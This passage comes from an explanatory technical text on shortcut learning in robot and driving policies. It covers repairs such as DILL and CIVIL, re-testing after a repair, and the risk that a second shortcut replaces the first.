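Another repair gives the policy an extra target that leaves out the viewpoint. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call their version DILL in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They first trained two encoders on short clips of robots. The task encoder learned to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same clip, for example with different viewpoints or backgrounds. The domain encoder learned to give similar codes to different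 clips with the same alteration. A penalty discouraged the two codes from overlapping.

The policy then learned to predict the task code of the next few frames from the current image and instruction. It also learned a summary of the current situation, which training pushed to be independent of the domain code. The policy chose its actions from the prediction and the summary, and neither encoder was needed after training.

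Kim and colleagues tested this on LIBERO with one group of tasks always filmed from the left and another always from the right, then swapped the views. All figures are percentages:

| Version | Success, swapped views | Shortcut degree | Success, usual views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0 | 73 | 68 |
| Ordinary cloning with the altered clips | 2 | 69 | 82 |
| Predicts a future code that still includes the view | 0 | 65 | 76 |
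| DILL without prediction | 62 | 3 | 50 |
| Full DILL | 58 | 5 | 66 |

Separating the task from the view removed the shortcut, and predicting the future was evidently not the cause. The version with no prediction lost the shortcut, while the version that predicted an ordinary future kept it. Merely adding the altered clips to the training data did not separate the task from the view. The results were similar on a physical robot. In swapped tests, ordinary cloning followed 29.7 per cent of commands, full DILL followed 80.2 per cent, and a version whose target was the present instead of the future followed 83.3 per cent. Prediction may help in other ways, since it raised success with the usual views from 50 to 66 per cent in simulation.

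The encoders took 273 GPU-hours to train, though developers can reuse them, and DILL increased the compute needed for later training on each new task by 42 per cent. It barely slowed the robot down. Its main limitation is that someone has to decide which alterations are irrelevant. The alterations used here covered viewpoint, background, lighting and image quality, but not the demonstrators' habits or the usual positions of objects. Kim and colleagues also warn that a background that is irrelevant in one task can matter in the next.

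### Asking people what matters

The demonstrator usually knows which objects matter and can point them out. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) had people stick small printed markers on the important objects and say what they were doing, such as "pick up the cup". Software found the marked and mentioned objects in each image and blacked out everything else. The researchers trained the policy on these masked images, and trained part of its internal representation to match the positions of the markers.

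No one marks a robot's surroundings while it works, so Dai and colleagues trained another encoder to produce the same internal features from the full images with the markers digitally removed. The robot then needs neither markers nor speech.

In one study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech or about 11 without. Trained on seven minutes of pooled data, the robot succeeded in more than 77 per cent of tests with the markers and speech and about 40 per cent with ordinary cloning. Eight of the ten had interacted with robots before, so complete beginners might do less well. People can also forget an important object or name an irrelevant one.

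The second encoder may reintroduce a shortcut. Suppose a bowl always stood beside the cup in the demonstrations. The mask hid the bowl from the policy, but the second encoder receives full images, in which the bowl's position still indicates the cup's. It could produce the right features by looking at the bowl. Dai and colleagues sometimes added images of new arrangements, with the relevant objects marked but no demonstration of what to do. These images are easy to collect and would break the link between bowl and cup, so skipping them seems unwise when such a pairing is the reason for the repair.

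### Repeating the original test

After any of these repairs, the tester should first repeat the test that exposed the shortcut, with the same starting positions, fills and scoring. The tester should also repeat the normal runs without a mask, because a repair can remove much of the policy's skill along with the shortcut, as scrubbing did to π0.5.

A good result on the old test may mean less after the repair than it did before. If the developers removed the input, covering it again can't change anything. If they hid it at random during training, they have trained the policy on the test itself. For example, if a grey patch covers the brake light in half of the training frames, the network can learn to watch the street when the patch is there and follow the lamp when it isn't. It will then brake for every pedestrian in the masked test but still hit pedestrians on the road, where the lamp is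 uncovered. Switching a visible lamp on and off would expose this, so a re-pairing test should follow the ablation whenever the repair involved masks.

Internal measurements can be just as misleading. Gerigk and colleagues tried a more direct repair that penalised the network for attending to images. They measured how much the instruction influenced the network's internal activity relative to the visual cue, and this measure rose above 90 per cent in every model. Yet π0 attempted the wrong task in 68 per cent of crossed tests and π0.5 in 79 per cent.

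The re-pairing test is also less informative if developers used it to tune the repair. Gerigk and colleagues chose $w$ partly by its effect on crossed tests, and they say there is not yet a reliable way to choose it from the usual pairings alone. Developers should therefore reserve some combinations for the final test, such as a third viewpoint or a task that played no part in the tuning. Kim and colleagues similarly tested their robot with cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, none of which were among the alterations used to train the encoders. Its success rate was 82.0 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for ordinary cloning.

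### A second shortcut behind the first

After developers remove the easiest cue, a policy may learn another shortcut instead of the intended signal. Suppose that on the training road, the verge gives the right steering direction in 99 per cent of frames, the skyline in 97 per cent, and the lane lines in 95 per cent because of glare. If developers make the verge useless, a network that relies on the single most accurate cue will switch to the skyline.

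Researchers have seen this in image classifiers. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) credits a 2023 study by Li and colleagues (not the group that tested VAD-Base) with documenting a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which reducing one shortcut makes a network rely more on another. The 2026 paper adds that any set of edits to the data covers only some of its shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the same warning and adds that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts.

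The effect may not be universal. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce several shortcuts at once in image and text networks, suggests that a weak shortcut can sometimes lower a network's reliance on a strong one. It also says that researchers don't yet know how multiple shortcuts interact. None of this work tested control policies.

The closest example in robotics comes from Zhao and colleagues, who removed the position input and then found that the overhead camera had become a problem. With the table at 100 centimetres, a policy with the overhead camera and two wide-angle wrist cameras failed every trial, while one with only the wrist cameras succeeded every time. With the pen holder 20 centimetres from its usual place, the first policy again failed every trial and the second succeeded in 80 per cent.

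In their earlier trials, removing the position input seems to have made the policy more dependent on its cameras. At 90 centimetres, with the overhead camera and one ordinary wrist camera, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials when it received the corrected hand height. Without any position input, it succeeded in 17, or about 22 according to another of their tables. The policy received the same kind of images in both cases, so the new overhead view did no harm until the policy had to rely on it. This doesn't prove that the overhead view was a shortcut, because the narrow wrist camera may not have captured something the position input supplied, and at 100 centimetres the overhead image may have been too unfamiliar. Recording where the robot released the pen would help test for a shortcut, because a robot that had learned the holder's usual place in the overhead image should keep going there.

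A tester can also find out whether the second shortcut is new. Suppose shifting the skyline changed the original policy's steering by only 0.1 degrees, but changes it by 1.2 degrees after a repair to stop the policy relying on the verge. The tester can cover the verge and shift the skyline again with the original policy. If the steering now changes by about 1.2 degrees, the original policy already had the skyline as a backup. If it still changes by 0.1 degrees, the reliance on the skyline probably developed during the repair. Testers can find a backup before any repair by covering suspected cues together, and developers can then deal with both cues at once. A shortcut that develops during the repair will show up only in tests of the repaired policy.

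Each repair usually means retraining the policy, so the list of suspected shortcuts has to start again from the repaired policy's own failures. The repaired policy may also reach situations that the old one never did, as Pomerleau's retrained network did after it crossed the bridge.
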